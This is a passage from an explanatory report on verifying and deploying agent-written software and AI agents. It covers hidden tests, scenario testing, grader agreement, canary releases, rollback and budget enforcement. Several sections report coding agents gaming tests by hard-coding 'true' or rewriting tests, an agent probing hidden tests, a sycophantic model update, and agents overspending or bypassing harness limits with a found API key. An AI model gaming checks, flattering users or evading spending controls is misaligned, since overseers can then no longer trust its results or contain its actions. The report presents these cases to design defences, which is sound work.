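StrongDM, an access-management software company, has tried to solve this problem for code that no person reads. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy describes the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). A three-person team began in July 2025 under rules that people must not write or review code. According to McCarthy, the coding agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true" to satisfy a narrow test. They could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

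A harness can prevent an agent from rewriting tests by storing them where the agent cannot edit them. It must also hide the tests, since an agent that can read them can write code that handles only the tested cases. Hiding them becomes less effective with repeated use because every reported failure reveals something about the hidden test. METR's example of an agent probing hidden tests through its submissions shows why the harness should run them in a separate environment and return as little detail as possible.

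StrongDM tests its software with scenarios, which it often keeps outside the codebase. Each scenario describes a task from beginning to end as a user would experience it. At the shop, one might describe a customer who returns two of three discounted items, asks where the refund is and then returns the third. The coding agents don't see this scenario while they write the payment code. StrongDM runs its software through many scenarios and estimates the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user, which it calls satisfaction.

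Test scenarios often need outside services, and running thousands of scenarios against the real services would be slow, costly or dangerous. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* that StrongDM used coding agents to build working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products from the services' public documentation. The team checked the copies against popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to the services, and aimed for full compatibility. The team could then simulate failures and run thousands of scenarios an hour.

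Such a copy inherits the gaps and errors in its sources. A client library's tests cover only the calls that library makes, and documentation may omit how a service behaves under heavy load or after a partial failure. If the shop's copy of its payment provider always confirms refunds immediately, tests won't show what the agent does when confirmation takes an hour. The owners can reduce this risk by regularly sending the same harmless requests to the copy and the real service and comparing the responses.

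A language model often has to judge the outcome, because a program can't easily tell whether a conversation would satisfy a customer. The owners should first compare the model's judgements with those of people on the same runs. Simple agreement can mislead them when most runs are good. In Jarmak's example, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five, and disagree on the other ten, with each failing five that the other passed. They agree on 90% of the items, but would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If one grader is a person whose labels are correct and the other is the model, the model catches only half of the bad runs despite its 90% agreement.

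Random samples also contain too few defective outputs to measure the detection rate. If 2% of outputs are defective, a sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one of them changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead describes labelling 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective outputs, then weighting the results to match how often each type occurs.

It is unclear how well StrongDM's whole arrangement works. McCarthy gives no defect rate or comparison with reviewed code. Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, which confirm that the system existed but not that its software was reliable. He also questioned the cost, because McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use.

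### Shared blind spots

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's check is circular. Testing works partly because the tester makes different assumptions and mistakes from the builder. When similar models write the code and judge the result, both may overlook the same problem. Adding more tests of the same kind won't fully remove that risk. At the shop, a model could misread "30 days" as calendar days when the policy means working days, both when writing the payment code and when grading the result.

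Hidden scenarios don't answer this objection. They stop the coding agent from copying the answers, but they don't correct a mistaken belief that the agent and the grader share. A person writing the scenarios can bring in other assumptions, but only for situations they think of.

Automated testing works best when it combines checks that work in different ways. In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues describe how agents at Datadog, a monitoring software company, built a reproduction of the database Redis. The first version passed its tests but was subtly wrong in many details. The team then ran a very simple model of the database alongside it and compared their answers after every operation. To find faults that depend on timing, the team used deterministic simulation, which controls the clock, injects failures and can replay any run exactly. They also used mathematical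 tools to check stated rules and Redis's own test suite to check compatibility. Finally, they sent the same workload to the new system and to the real Redis. Monitoring showed that the new system used eight times as much memory, a problem that correctness tests are not designed to catch.

In the other system, which reproduces the Kafka data-streaming service, simulation found a bug that lost data when a disk failed at a particular moment. This finding doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, because anyone can replay the simulated disk failure and see that a message the system had acknowledged is missing. Keles and colleagues say the checks may be incomplete and propose using production data to improve them.

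This answers the objection only where engineers can state what must be true of the software or have something to compare it with. Redis and Kafka already existed, so Datadog's team could consult working programs and years of experience with them. Egashira and colleagues point out that new software starts with neither a reference program nor a test suite. Datadog's team also chose the rules, strengthened the checks and approved the architecture. The systems ran in staging environments, and the results come from Datadog, which has a commercial interest in monitoring.

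Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of the company HumanLayer, ran one such factory for about four months without anyone reading the code. It ended in a major failure that people had to debug painstakingly by hand. Osmani warns that code can deteriorate while the tests keep passing. This is a second-hand account of one case without published measurements, so it cannot show how often such projects fail. It does illustrate a limit of automated testing, since tests of current behaviour rarely measure whether anyone can still change the program safely.

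The shop can apply the reply in part. It can check that refunds never exceed payments by comparing numbers in the ledger, without relying on a grading model's output. No comparable rule can settle whether a photograph shows a damaged coat, so the owners still need people to label those cases.

### A release gate for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's owners want to release an agent if it decides 95% of requests correctly, but not if it decides only 90% correctly. They draw past requests at random, have clerks establish the right decision for each, and run the agent once on each request in a simulated shop. If the agent fails each trial with probability q, the chance that it fails at most c of n trials is the sum of C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to c, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail.

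| Trials | Failures allowed | 90% agent passes | 95% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 39% | 74% |
| 100 | 5 | 6% | 62% |
| 200 | 12 | 3% | 80% |
| 400 | 28 | 2% | 97% |

A test with 20 trials is close to useless for this decision. About 200 trials are enough if the owners accept a 20% chance of holding back the better agent. If they don't know the old version's success rate and must measure both versions on separate requests, they need roughly 340 trials of each. Running both versions on the same requests and comparing the results request by request, as Jarmak advises, usually reduces that number.

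Each trial should use a different request. Running 40 requests five times each also produces 200 results, but an agent that misunderstands a request will often fail it repeatedly. If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, those 200 results estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 67 independent ones. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency.

Coding agents also make the 200-trial gate less reliable because they can produce many versions with little effort. If they submit 20 versions that each succeed on 90% of requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 48%. Requiring passing versions to pass again on 200 fresh requests cuts this to about 2%, but a version with a 95% success rate would then pass both rounds only 63% of the time.

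All these figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader misses half of the wrong decisions and never rejects a correct one, a 90% agent gets the same score on average as a 95% agent. It will pass the 200-trial gate 80% of the time and a 400-trial gate 97% of the time, so adding trials only makes the owners more confident in the wrong result.

Even an agent whose true accuracy is 95% would make 100 wrong decisions a day at the shop. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets the 99.9% target, the owners would need to test it on 2,995 different requests with known correct answers and see no failures. That may be feasible for simple returns, but it would be expensive for disputed ones.

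### The verdict on testing

Automated testing is a mature way to check that code still does what was specified. The guarantee is exact, since an engineer can state which version passed which tests in which environment. The pipeline can enforce it if the agent cannot edit the tests or the release rule, and mutation testing can check the tests by introducing faults they should catch. Leith, who had no part in making the model, showed that tests can check agent-written code in this way. The guarantee does not cover behaviour that the tests leave out. Establishing that new software meets its specification is only partly solved, since the best agent in *TestSuiteBench* missed 44.5% of the planted faults.

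Testing agent behaviour is a partly solved problem. The shop can run hundreds of trials, enforce a threshold and plant faults to check that the grader detects them. But Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for deciding when a set of agent tests is sufficient, and common testing tools offer little support for checking traces or replaying runs. The shop can report that its agent passed 188 of 200 chosen requests according to a particular grader, but it can't yet turn that result into an equally precise guarantee for next month's customers, whose requests may differ from those in the test.

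## Canary releases and rollback

Tests cover only the requests that someone thought to include, so a canary release tries the new version on a few real customers and compares it with the old version before giving it to more of them. If the new version does worse, the operators roll it back, meaning they restore the old one. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

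Google's *Canarying Releases* illustrates the benefit with a web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. A full release would expose every customer to that failure rate. If the new version receives only 5% of traffic, it causes 1% of all requests to fail, and the operators learn about the bug while using a twentieth as much of their error budget.

### From candidate to full release

Once the shop's partial-refund code has passed its tests, the pipeline freezes this candidate so that it cannot change during the comparison. The pipeline then starts two fresh copies of the payment service, one running the candidate and the other running the version already in production. A router sends 5% of requests to each copy, while the existing servers handle the other 90%.

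The second copy makes the comparison fair. A server that has run for weeks has filled its caches, so a newly started candidate could look slow beside it for reasons unrelated to the code. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for an open-source release tool, therefore recommends a baseline that starts at the same time as the candidate, at the same size and with the same kind of traffic. Comparing the service before and after a full switch is even riskier, because customers may behave differently on a Monday than over the weekend.

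The router should also keep each customer in one group. Otherwise, a customer who gets too small a refund from the candidate might write again and reach the old version, and the old version's results would then include a problem that the candidate caused.

Google suggests judging the candidate by no more than about a dozen measures that track problems users notice. Error rates and response times usually qualify, but processor use can rise without affecting users. Limits that are too strict cause false alarms, and operators who see many false alarms start ignoring the canary. Spinnaker's guidance warns that a failure can also be missed when one measure fails but its group passes overall. Its suggested starting point is three one-hour runs, each scored out of 100. Any score below 75 ends the canary immediately, and the final run must score at least 95.

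If the candidate passes, the operators increase its share of traffic in stages. They use the first stage to look for severe faults, such as the fivefold rise in crashes that Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives as an example. Later stages have enough traffic to show smaller differences. If the result is unclear, the operators can keep the candidate's share unchanged.

Coding agents can produce changes faster than this schedule can release them. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. At three hours each, only eight fit into a day. If the shop's 20 coding agents each finish one change a day, the backlog will grow by twelve changes a day. Bundling several changes into each canary would clear the queue, but a regression would be harder to trace, and a rollback would remove the good changes along with the bad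 one.

A feature flag gives operators more control because they can install code without turning it on. The shop can install the partial-refund code on every server with the flag off, turn it on for its own staff, then for one country, and turn it off again within seconds. The flag must be stored where the coding agents cannot change it, or the agent that wrote the feature could also release it. In a blue/green deployment, operators keep two complete copies of the system and move all traffic from one to the other. Moving it back is easy, but this needs twice the servers, and unless the operators split the traffic, they can only compare results from before and after the switch.

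### When part of a change skips the stages

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program, called a sensor, that monitors Windows computers for attacks. It released the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. To react quickly to new threats, it sent detection rules separately as data files, which it did not release in stages.

On 19 July 2024, a new rule made CrowdStrike's sensor read a 21st input when the code supplied only 20, and the computers running it crashed. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so neither the tests nor several successful releases had triggered the fault, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, a Microsoft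 estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. A first stage of 1% would have limited the crashes to roughly 85,000 devices if the operators had waited for results before expanding the release. CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment for these files.

A staged rollout can also finish without running the faulty code. On 29 May 2025, Google Cloud added a feature to Service Control, a component that checks requests against usage policies (Google's report, copied on the status page of Ventrata, a customer). Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy change of that kind was made with blank fields in it. The policy data reached every region within seconds, and the new code crashed everywhere (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025).

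The outage lasted three hours, according to a preliminary Google statement reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google later concluded a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. A flag on its own does not make the faulty code run, so someone would also have had to turn the feature on in staging with data like the blank policy.

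Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, had a related failure on 18 November 2025. Its engineers were gradually changing permissions on a database cluster. Every five minutes, a query on that cluster produced a file used to detect automated visitors, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network. When the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, it returned duplicate rows. These pushed the file over a limit of 200 entries, and the software that read it failed.

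The gradual database change made the outage harder to diagnose. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare (2025) first suspected an attack. Customers began seeing errors at 11:28. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30, so they spent most of the three hours finding the cause. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes new tools for safer configuration changes, including Snapstone. Cloudflare believes the completed work would have prevented the outage.

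All three companies released their code or database changes in stages but let data that could crash the code go everywhere at once. The shop would make the same mistake if it released new payment code through a canary but changed the refund agent's prompt for all customers at once.

### How many requests a comparison needs

A canary has to distinguish a worse version from bad luck. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two versions' true failure rates (success rates give the same answer). The number of requests needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

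n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, so two equally good versions will trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. The squared sum, (z₁ + z₂)², is about 7.85.

For a rise in errors from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, which gives about 2,300 requests per arm. For a fall in refund success from 90% to 88%, the bracket is 0.1956 and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives about 3,800 requests per arm. The refund agent's canary gets 5% of 2,000 daily requests, or 100 requests a day.

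| Change to detect | Requests per arm | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 90% to 70% | 59 | Less than 1 |
| Errors rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 |
| Success falls from 90% to 88% | 3,800 | 38 |
| Errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 235 |

A website with a million requests a day would collect 2,300 in a 5% canary in just over an hour. The refund agent would need 38 days for its two-point comparison, and detecting twice as many errors as a 99.9% target allows would take most of a year. In the three hours Spinnaker uses as a starting point, the agent's canary would receive about a dozen requests.

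Giving the candidate more traffic shortens the test. If each version handles half the requests, the two-point comparison takes under four days. This need not harm more customers in total, because a version that is two points worse makes about 77 extra mistakes in 3,800 requests, whether those requests take four days or 38.

Giving the new version a small share of customers is more useful when results arrive late. If clerks check decisions a day after the agent makes them, a disastrous version reaches 100 customers at a 5% share and 1,000 at a half share before anyone notices. The shop can therefore start at 5% for a day or two to rule out a large fall, then move to half to detect smaller differences. But someone must still judge about 7,700 decisions across the two arms, which would take one clerk 77 working days at 100 decisions a day.

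### Looking at the results early

Operators want to stop a bad canary before the planned sample is complete, but the formula assumes that they test only once, at the end. If they test at the 5% level every day for 38 days and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to roughly 30%, because each test can produce one.

Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single-look test would. A standard design from clinical trials has five looks and stops at any of them only if the difference would arise by chance less than 1.6% of the time. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but the test may need 23% more requests, so the refund canary could run for 47 days instead of 38. However, it can stop after nine days if success in the sample has fallen by about 3.5 points. Another design requires much stronger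 evidence at the early looks. It adds only about 3% to the maximum sample, but it stops at the first look only if success has fallen by more than seven points.

Some failures justify ending a canary release without a statistical test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) allows fixed operational limits as an alternative to sequential tests. At the shop, a single refund larger than the purchase price could end the canary.

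### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, operators send copies of live requests to the candidate version but use only the old version's outputs to serve customers. Because both versions receive the same requests, operators can focus on the ones where the outputs differ.

Suppose the candidate is wrong and the old version right on 4% of all requests, and the reverse is true on 2%. The success rate again falls by two points, and the versions disagree on 6% of requests. The shop now needs about 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.0004, or 1,200, requests, which is less than a day's traffic. Clerks have to judge only the 70 or so requests on which the versions disagree, since the others cannot affect the difference. An agent's answers to the same request can also vary between runs. If that raised the disagreement to 20%, the shop would need about 3,900 requests and nearly 800 judgements, still far fewer than in the ordinary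 canary.

Shadow runs are less realistic than live ones. A shadow agent must not pay real refunds, so the harness has to substitute a stand-in for every tool that changes something. If the candidate asks the customer a different question from the live agent, the customer's recorded answer does not fit. Shadow runs therefore suit single decisions better than long conversations. Google adds that the two systems may affect each other through shared components such as caches, which can make the candidate look faster than it is.

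### What is harder with agents

Because a wrong refund produces no error code, operators may not learn of it until a clerk checks it or a customer complains. Meanwhile, they can watch faster signals. Huo and colleagues recommend setting alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and having domain experts regularly inspect sampled traces. These signals reveal a stuck agent more readily than one that confidently applies the wrong policy.

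A canary release can mislead if its metrics reward bad behaviour, and including more users does not correct the error. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The company later acknowledged that its automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could make the same mistake, because an agent that refunded everyone would probably raise customer satisfaction and reduce complaints.

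The model may change even when the team using it releases nothing. Anthropic's September 2025 post-mortem describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers over several weeks. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

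A problem that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes the average. If those requests failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 10.08%, and a canary would need about 2.2 million requests per arm to detect the difference. Both arms of the shop's canary also use the same provider, so they would get worse together and comparing them would not reveal the problem. For this reason, Google advises checking canaries against absolute targets as well as against the control. The shop could also send the agent a fixed set of requests with known answers every day, whether or not it has released anything. If the model has become worse, the shop can roll back only if the provider still offers the earlier version.

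A change to the agent's prompt, tools or memory also makes a new version, so the shop has to freeze all three. Memory is difficult to freeze because an agent that stores lessons from each refund may no longer be the same agent after 38 days. Under Lonkar's rule, a candidate must not change itself during the canary unless the operators treat each resulting version as a new candidate.

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem for robots controlled by language models. A robot's safety certificate may refer to a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified system, and an ordinary canary release changes that fingerprint. ICAN-DEPLOY calculates the fingerprint from items such as the prompt, the policies and the names of the robot's capabilities, but not the capabilities' versions, so a robot can receive a new version of "grasp" without a change of fingerprint.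 The fingerprint stayed the same throughout 100 canary cycles on a simulated robot arm. The certificate therefore still matches the fingerprint after an update, but this does not show that the new "grasp" is as safe as the old one. An operator investigating a failure also needs a separate record of which versions were running.

### Limiting what the candidate can do

Sending 5% of traffic to the candidate limits how many requests it handles, but not how much damage any one request can do. Lonkar therefore proposes canaries that also restrict which customers the agent serves, which tools and data it can use, how many tool calls it makes, how long it runs and how much it spends. Splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarizes documents, but Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or human approval of each action may be more appropriate for one that changes records.

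The shop could give a new refund agent 100 requests a day, a limit of 50 euros per refund and no access to the rest of the orders table. The agent could then refund at most 5,000 euros aday, if the payment service allows only one refund per request. But the restrictions also make the canary less representative, because the shop can't see how the agent handles a refund of 150 euros. The shop would have to loosen them in stages, just as it increases the agent's share of traffic.

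Lonkar's framework adds a statistical gate before the canary for agents that propose changes to themselves, such as a new prompt or memory. A separate process tests the frozen candidate on fresh data. The candidate must improve on a main objective and must not lose more than a set amount on any protected ability. To guard against gradual decline, the process compares protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version instead of the latest release. A refund agent that lost half a percentage point in each of ten releases would fall from 90% to 85%, but a canary designed to detect two-point falls would detect any one of those steps only about 11% of the time.

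Lonkar tested only the statistical gate, in a simulation with no real agent and no canary. Each simulated candidate was either 0.25 better or 0.10 worse than the current version, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25, a gate that used its scores without correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A gate that measured the evaluator's bias on a separate sample and corrected for it accepted no harmful candidates. But when that sample understated the bias, the corrected gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns.

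The protection also requires a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, a single test of the first candidate, with a margin of 0.10 to spare, takes 84,564 observations, or 42 days of all the shop's refund requests. The method needs so many because its guarantee covers an endless series of candidates and requires few assumptions about the scores. The simulation supports measuring an evaluator's bias before trusting it, but it did not test whether the proposed canary limits would contain a real agent.

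### What rollback restores

Rolling back an ordinary service means sending its traffic back to the old version, and a deployment tool can do this automatically when a metric crosses its limit. The old version must still work with any data the new one has written. If new code for partial refunds stores refunds in a new format, the old code may be unable to read them. Engineers usually avoid this by releasing code that can read both formats before releasing code that writes the new one.

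An agent needs a fuller recovery package. Lonkar's includes the earlier configuration, compatible versions of the tools and memory format, feature flags and routing settings. If the candidate has written errors to a shared memory, the old agent will use them unless the operators also restore a snapshot. Rollback can fail halfway, for example if the software managing the canary crashes and leaves the candidate running. Qin and colleagues make the software restore the old version before it reports the error. They injected 50 crashes during canaries to check that the fingerprint stayed stable.

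Rollback does not recover money already paid or reverse other actions the software has taken. After a 38-day canary at 88% success, the refund agent will have made about 460 wrong decisions. The shop has to correct these separately, for example by paying a customer the missing amount, and it cannot correct some effects, such as the disclosure of an address. Conventional software can have the same problem, as CrowdStrike's outage shows. Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that came online later, but did not by itself repair those already stuck in a cycle of crashes. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike could report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

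### The verdict on canaries and rollback

Canary release is a mature practice for ordinary programs when failures show up quickly. Engineers can state what share of traffic is at risk and what size of regression the comparison should detect. A router outside the program enforces the share, and a tester can release a deliberately faulty version to see whether the canary stops it. The published evidence is favourable but more limited than the practice's reputation suggests, and both reports cited here are companies' accounts of their own systems. Waze, a navigation company owned by Google, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). CloudKitchens, which puts more than 80% of its service releases through canaries, reports significant reliability improvements (Dauginis and Chen, *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*).

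Canary releases are also mature for code that agents write, because a canary measures a running program the same way whoever wrote it. This rating applies only to changes that pass through the canary, and it covers crashes, errors and delays but not wrong results that nobody checks. Rollback of code and configuration is mature within the same limits, as long as the old version can read data written by the new one.

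Canary releases are partly solved for agent behaviour. A router can cap an agent's share of requests as firmly as a program's, and a tester can plant a bad version. But detecting a regression depends on correct labels, enough traffic and a model that stays the same, and the team releasing the agent controls only some of these. The fourth question also has no positive answer, because neither Lonkar, in a simulation, nor Qin and colleagues, in robot trials, measured how often a canary catches a worse agent.

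## Budget enforcement

Limits during a canary release protect customers from a new version. An agent in full service still needs a budget that caps the money, tokens, time or tool calls it may use, because the agent decides how many calls to make. This differs from an error budget, which counts failures. Engineers have made much more progress on enforcing budgets than on deciding how large they should be.

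### What a limit can cap

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens its model uses, from its external budget, such as the money and stock its actions commit. The shop's refund agent needs a limit on both. The payment service already caps each refund at 200 euros, and a daily cap of 10,000 euros would also limit the loss from many smaller refunds.

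Agent frameworks' internal budgets mostly limit steps and running time rather than money. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, compared eight frameworks and found that all could limit both but none had a cost budget. A step limit is a poor substitute for one because the harness resends the whole record to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, a 50-step run sends 2.55 million input tokens and a 100-step run sends 10.1 million. Doubling the steps therefore roughly quadruples the input bill, before any discount for repeated text.

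The simpler limits are still useful. A time limit catches an agent that is stuck waiting without spending anything, and a limit on tool calls protects the service behind the tool. Capping the number of concurrent workers limits how fast they can spend money.

### Where the limit has to sit

| Place | What enforces the limit | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing outside the model | Any spending |
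| Harness | The code that runs the loop | Calls from other programs, or any call if the agent can edit the harness |
| Gateway, a server between the agents and the model provider | The server, which holds the provider's key | Calls made with another key, and spending on anything but models |
| Provider's billing | The provider | Spending that billing has not yet counted, and other providers' charges |

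Experiments confirm that stating a limit in the prompt does not enforce it. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), strong models often exceeded a fixed budget even when shown the cost after every tool call, because they kept retrying and exploring without progress. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that most models responded to higher prices but still made more calls than the prompt allowed.

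A spending limit set in an agent's harness works only if every model call goes through the harness. A coding agent that finds the provider's API key in a settings file can write a script that calls the model directly. A gateway prevents this by storing the key where the agent can't reach it. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that caps each developer's spending by day, week or month. It checks every request but starts blocking only after the developer has passed the cap, so the request that exceeds the cap still goes through.

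Providers offer limits of their own, some of which only send a warning. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests continue after an alert but fail once spending reaches a hard limit. Spending can slightly exceed the hard limit because enforcement is not instantaneous. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* adds that a project and its organization can each have a limit. Anthropic also rejects requests once an organization reaches its enforced limit, and customers can set a lower one (*Rate limits*). Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace.

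Monthly caps are too coarse to control a single agent. If the shop's coding agents and its refund agent share a project, one looping coding agent can use up their monthly budget, which also stops refunds. The shop should put the refund agent in a separate project.

Whether a provider's limit blocks requests can also change. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project cap that was described as rejecting requests above it. A customer later wrote in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the limits only triggered notifications. OpenAI now documents hard limits again, but Bitcot_Kaushal, in *LangSmith continues making OpenAI API calls after OpenAI billing threshold is reached*, reports exceeding one after enabling it. The cause is unclear. An owner can test a limit by setting it to a few dollars on a spare project and deliberately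 trying to exceed it.

### Reserving before spending

Checking the balance before each call is not enough to enforce a budget when calls run in parallel. Suppose the limit is $100, the agents have spent $96, and five of them each try to make a $3 call at the same time. Each call is checked against a projected total of $99, so all five pass and the actual total reaches $111.

The solution is to reserve the money before the call. Let L be the limit, S the settled spending, and R the sum of outstanding reservations.

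1. Calculate m, the most the call can cost.
2. If S + R + m is greater than L, refuse the call. Otherwise add m to R.
3. Make the call.
4. When the actual cost c arrives, subtract m from R and add c to S.

The second step must be indivisible, so that no other call can read the balance after the check but before the reservation. In the example, the first call raises S + R to $99. The second call would raise it to $102, so the gateway refuses that call. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, S + R never exceeds L.

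A call's maximum cost is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the cap on output tokens times the output price. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 40,000 input tokens and a cap of 8,000 output tokens can cost up to $0.40. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.225, and settlement frees the remaining $0.175 that was reserved.

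In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race with three subagents sharing a limit of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a US cent. Each call cost 23 units. With an unprotected counter, all three subagents passed the check and spent a total of 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, no trial exceeded the limit. The model's settings made the trials nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often the race occurs in practice.

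Reserving units in advance also blocked a call that would have fit within the budget. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but their reservations came to 62, so only one subagent ran. If the harness had queued the refused calls, it could have admitted a second once the first had settled. In another version, Khan divided the 60 units among the subagents in advance. Each received 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could run.

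Some widely used tools do not reserve budget before a call. Khan gave a retrying agent a two-cent limit under five controls, including the LiteLLM gateway and step limits in three frameworks. The agent overspent under all five in all 30 runs because the controls either counted steps or checked the cost after each call. A single call costs a large part of two cents, and the same overshoot would hardly matter against a $50 limit unless many calls were running at once. Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for a package of agent controls, has an example that checks a task's estimated cost beforehand and records the actual cost afterwards, but does not reserve the estimated amount in between. It stops an agent at 95% of a $50 daily budget, which leaves $2.50, enough for one task at the example's $2 limit but not for two in parallel.

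Reserving money before each call works well only if the estimate of the call's maximum cost is accurate. Khan's default estimator, which uses the length of the text, reserved about six times the actual cost of calls on average. In a live trial with this estimator and a five-cent limit, the system served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest with 19% of the money unspent. Using the provider's token counter brought reservations close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

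Underestimates are more dangerous because they break the guarantee. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee on the grounds that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap doesn't limit. Many current agents run on such models, so their owners need to check what the provider's cap covers and, if necessary, limit reasoning separately. The guarantee also fails if the provider raises its prices or underreports usage.

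### When the reply never arrives

A reservation is easy to settle when the call returns, but a lost reply can lead to overspending. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, where two workers may make one payment each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the controller treats A as failed and releases its allowance, which B also spends. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments under a limit of two.

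Zhu and Wang keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until authenticated proof shows either that it happened or that it did not and no longer can. If that proof never arrives, the system writes the money off. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies a similar rule to tokens, files and computing time, charging the full reservation when it has no better measurement. Under both rules, a run of lost replies can use up a budget without much work getting done.

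If a network failure prevents two sites from communicating, they must not both spend the last $3, so each can safely spend only the budget it received before the failure. Zhu and Wang proved their rules under stated assumptions and tested them by crashing two cooperating processes at chosen moments, but did not test them with live models or in production.

Subagents can also cause overspending, even when every message arrives. If an agent with a $10 limit starts five subagents, each with a new $10 limit, the group can spend $60. Ye and Tan require the subagents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. *Agent libOS* instead charges each use to the agent that made it and to every agent above it.

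### Runaway loops

Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another lost $235 in four days when Anthropic's Claude Code got stuck repeatedly compacting its conversation history. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the reports show that overspending recurs but not how common it is. The wider catalogue has 110 entries, including missing features and requests. Repeated retries formed its largest group, although two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the causes.

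The best-known case is much larger but less well documented, and both accounts cited here are second-hand. Ye and Tan describe four research agents, two of which asked each other for clarification over eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Hemingway (2026) tells the same story in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* and adds that every health check kept passing.

If the figures are right, the loop cost about $178 an hour. A daily limit of $200 would have stopped it after a little over an hour, but the loop could have restarted each morning and cost $2,200 over the eleven days. A $200 limit on the whole task would have ended the loop on the first day. A limit that resets needs an alarm, or a rule that the agent stays stopped until someone checks it.

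Retries multiply when several layers of software each have their own. If the agent, the harness and the client library all try three times, one failing request becomes 27 calls. Jarmak points out that unrestricted retries also add load just when a service has lost capacity. The layers should share one retry allowance, and each attempt should require its own reservation.

Reaching a limit can trigger retries. Anthropic returns the same type of error for an exhausted spending limit as for a temporary excess of requests. Automatic retries then keep failing until access resumes, which may not happen until next month. The response contains a separate code for the spending limit, and the harness should read it and stop.

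### Stopping partway through

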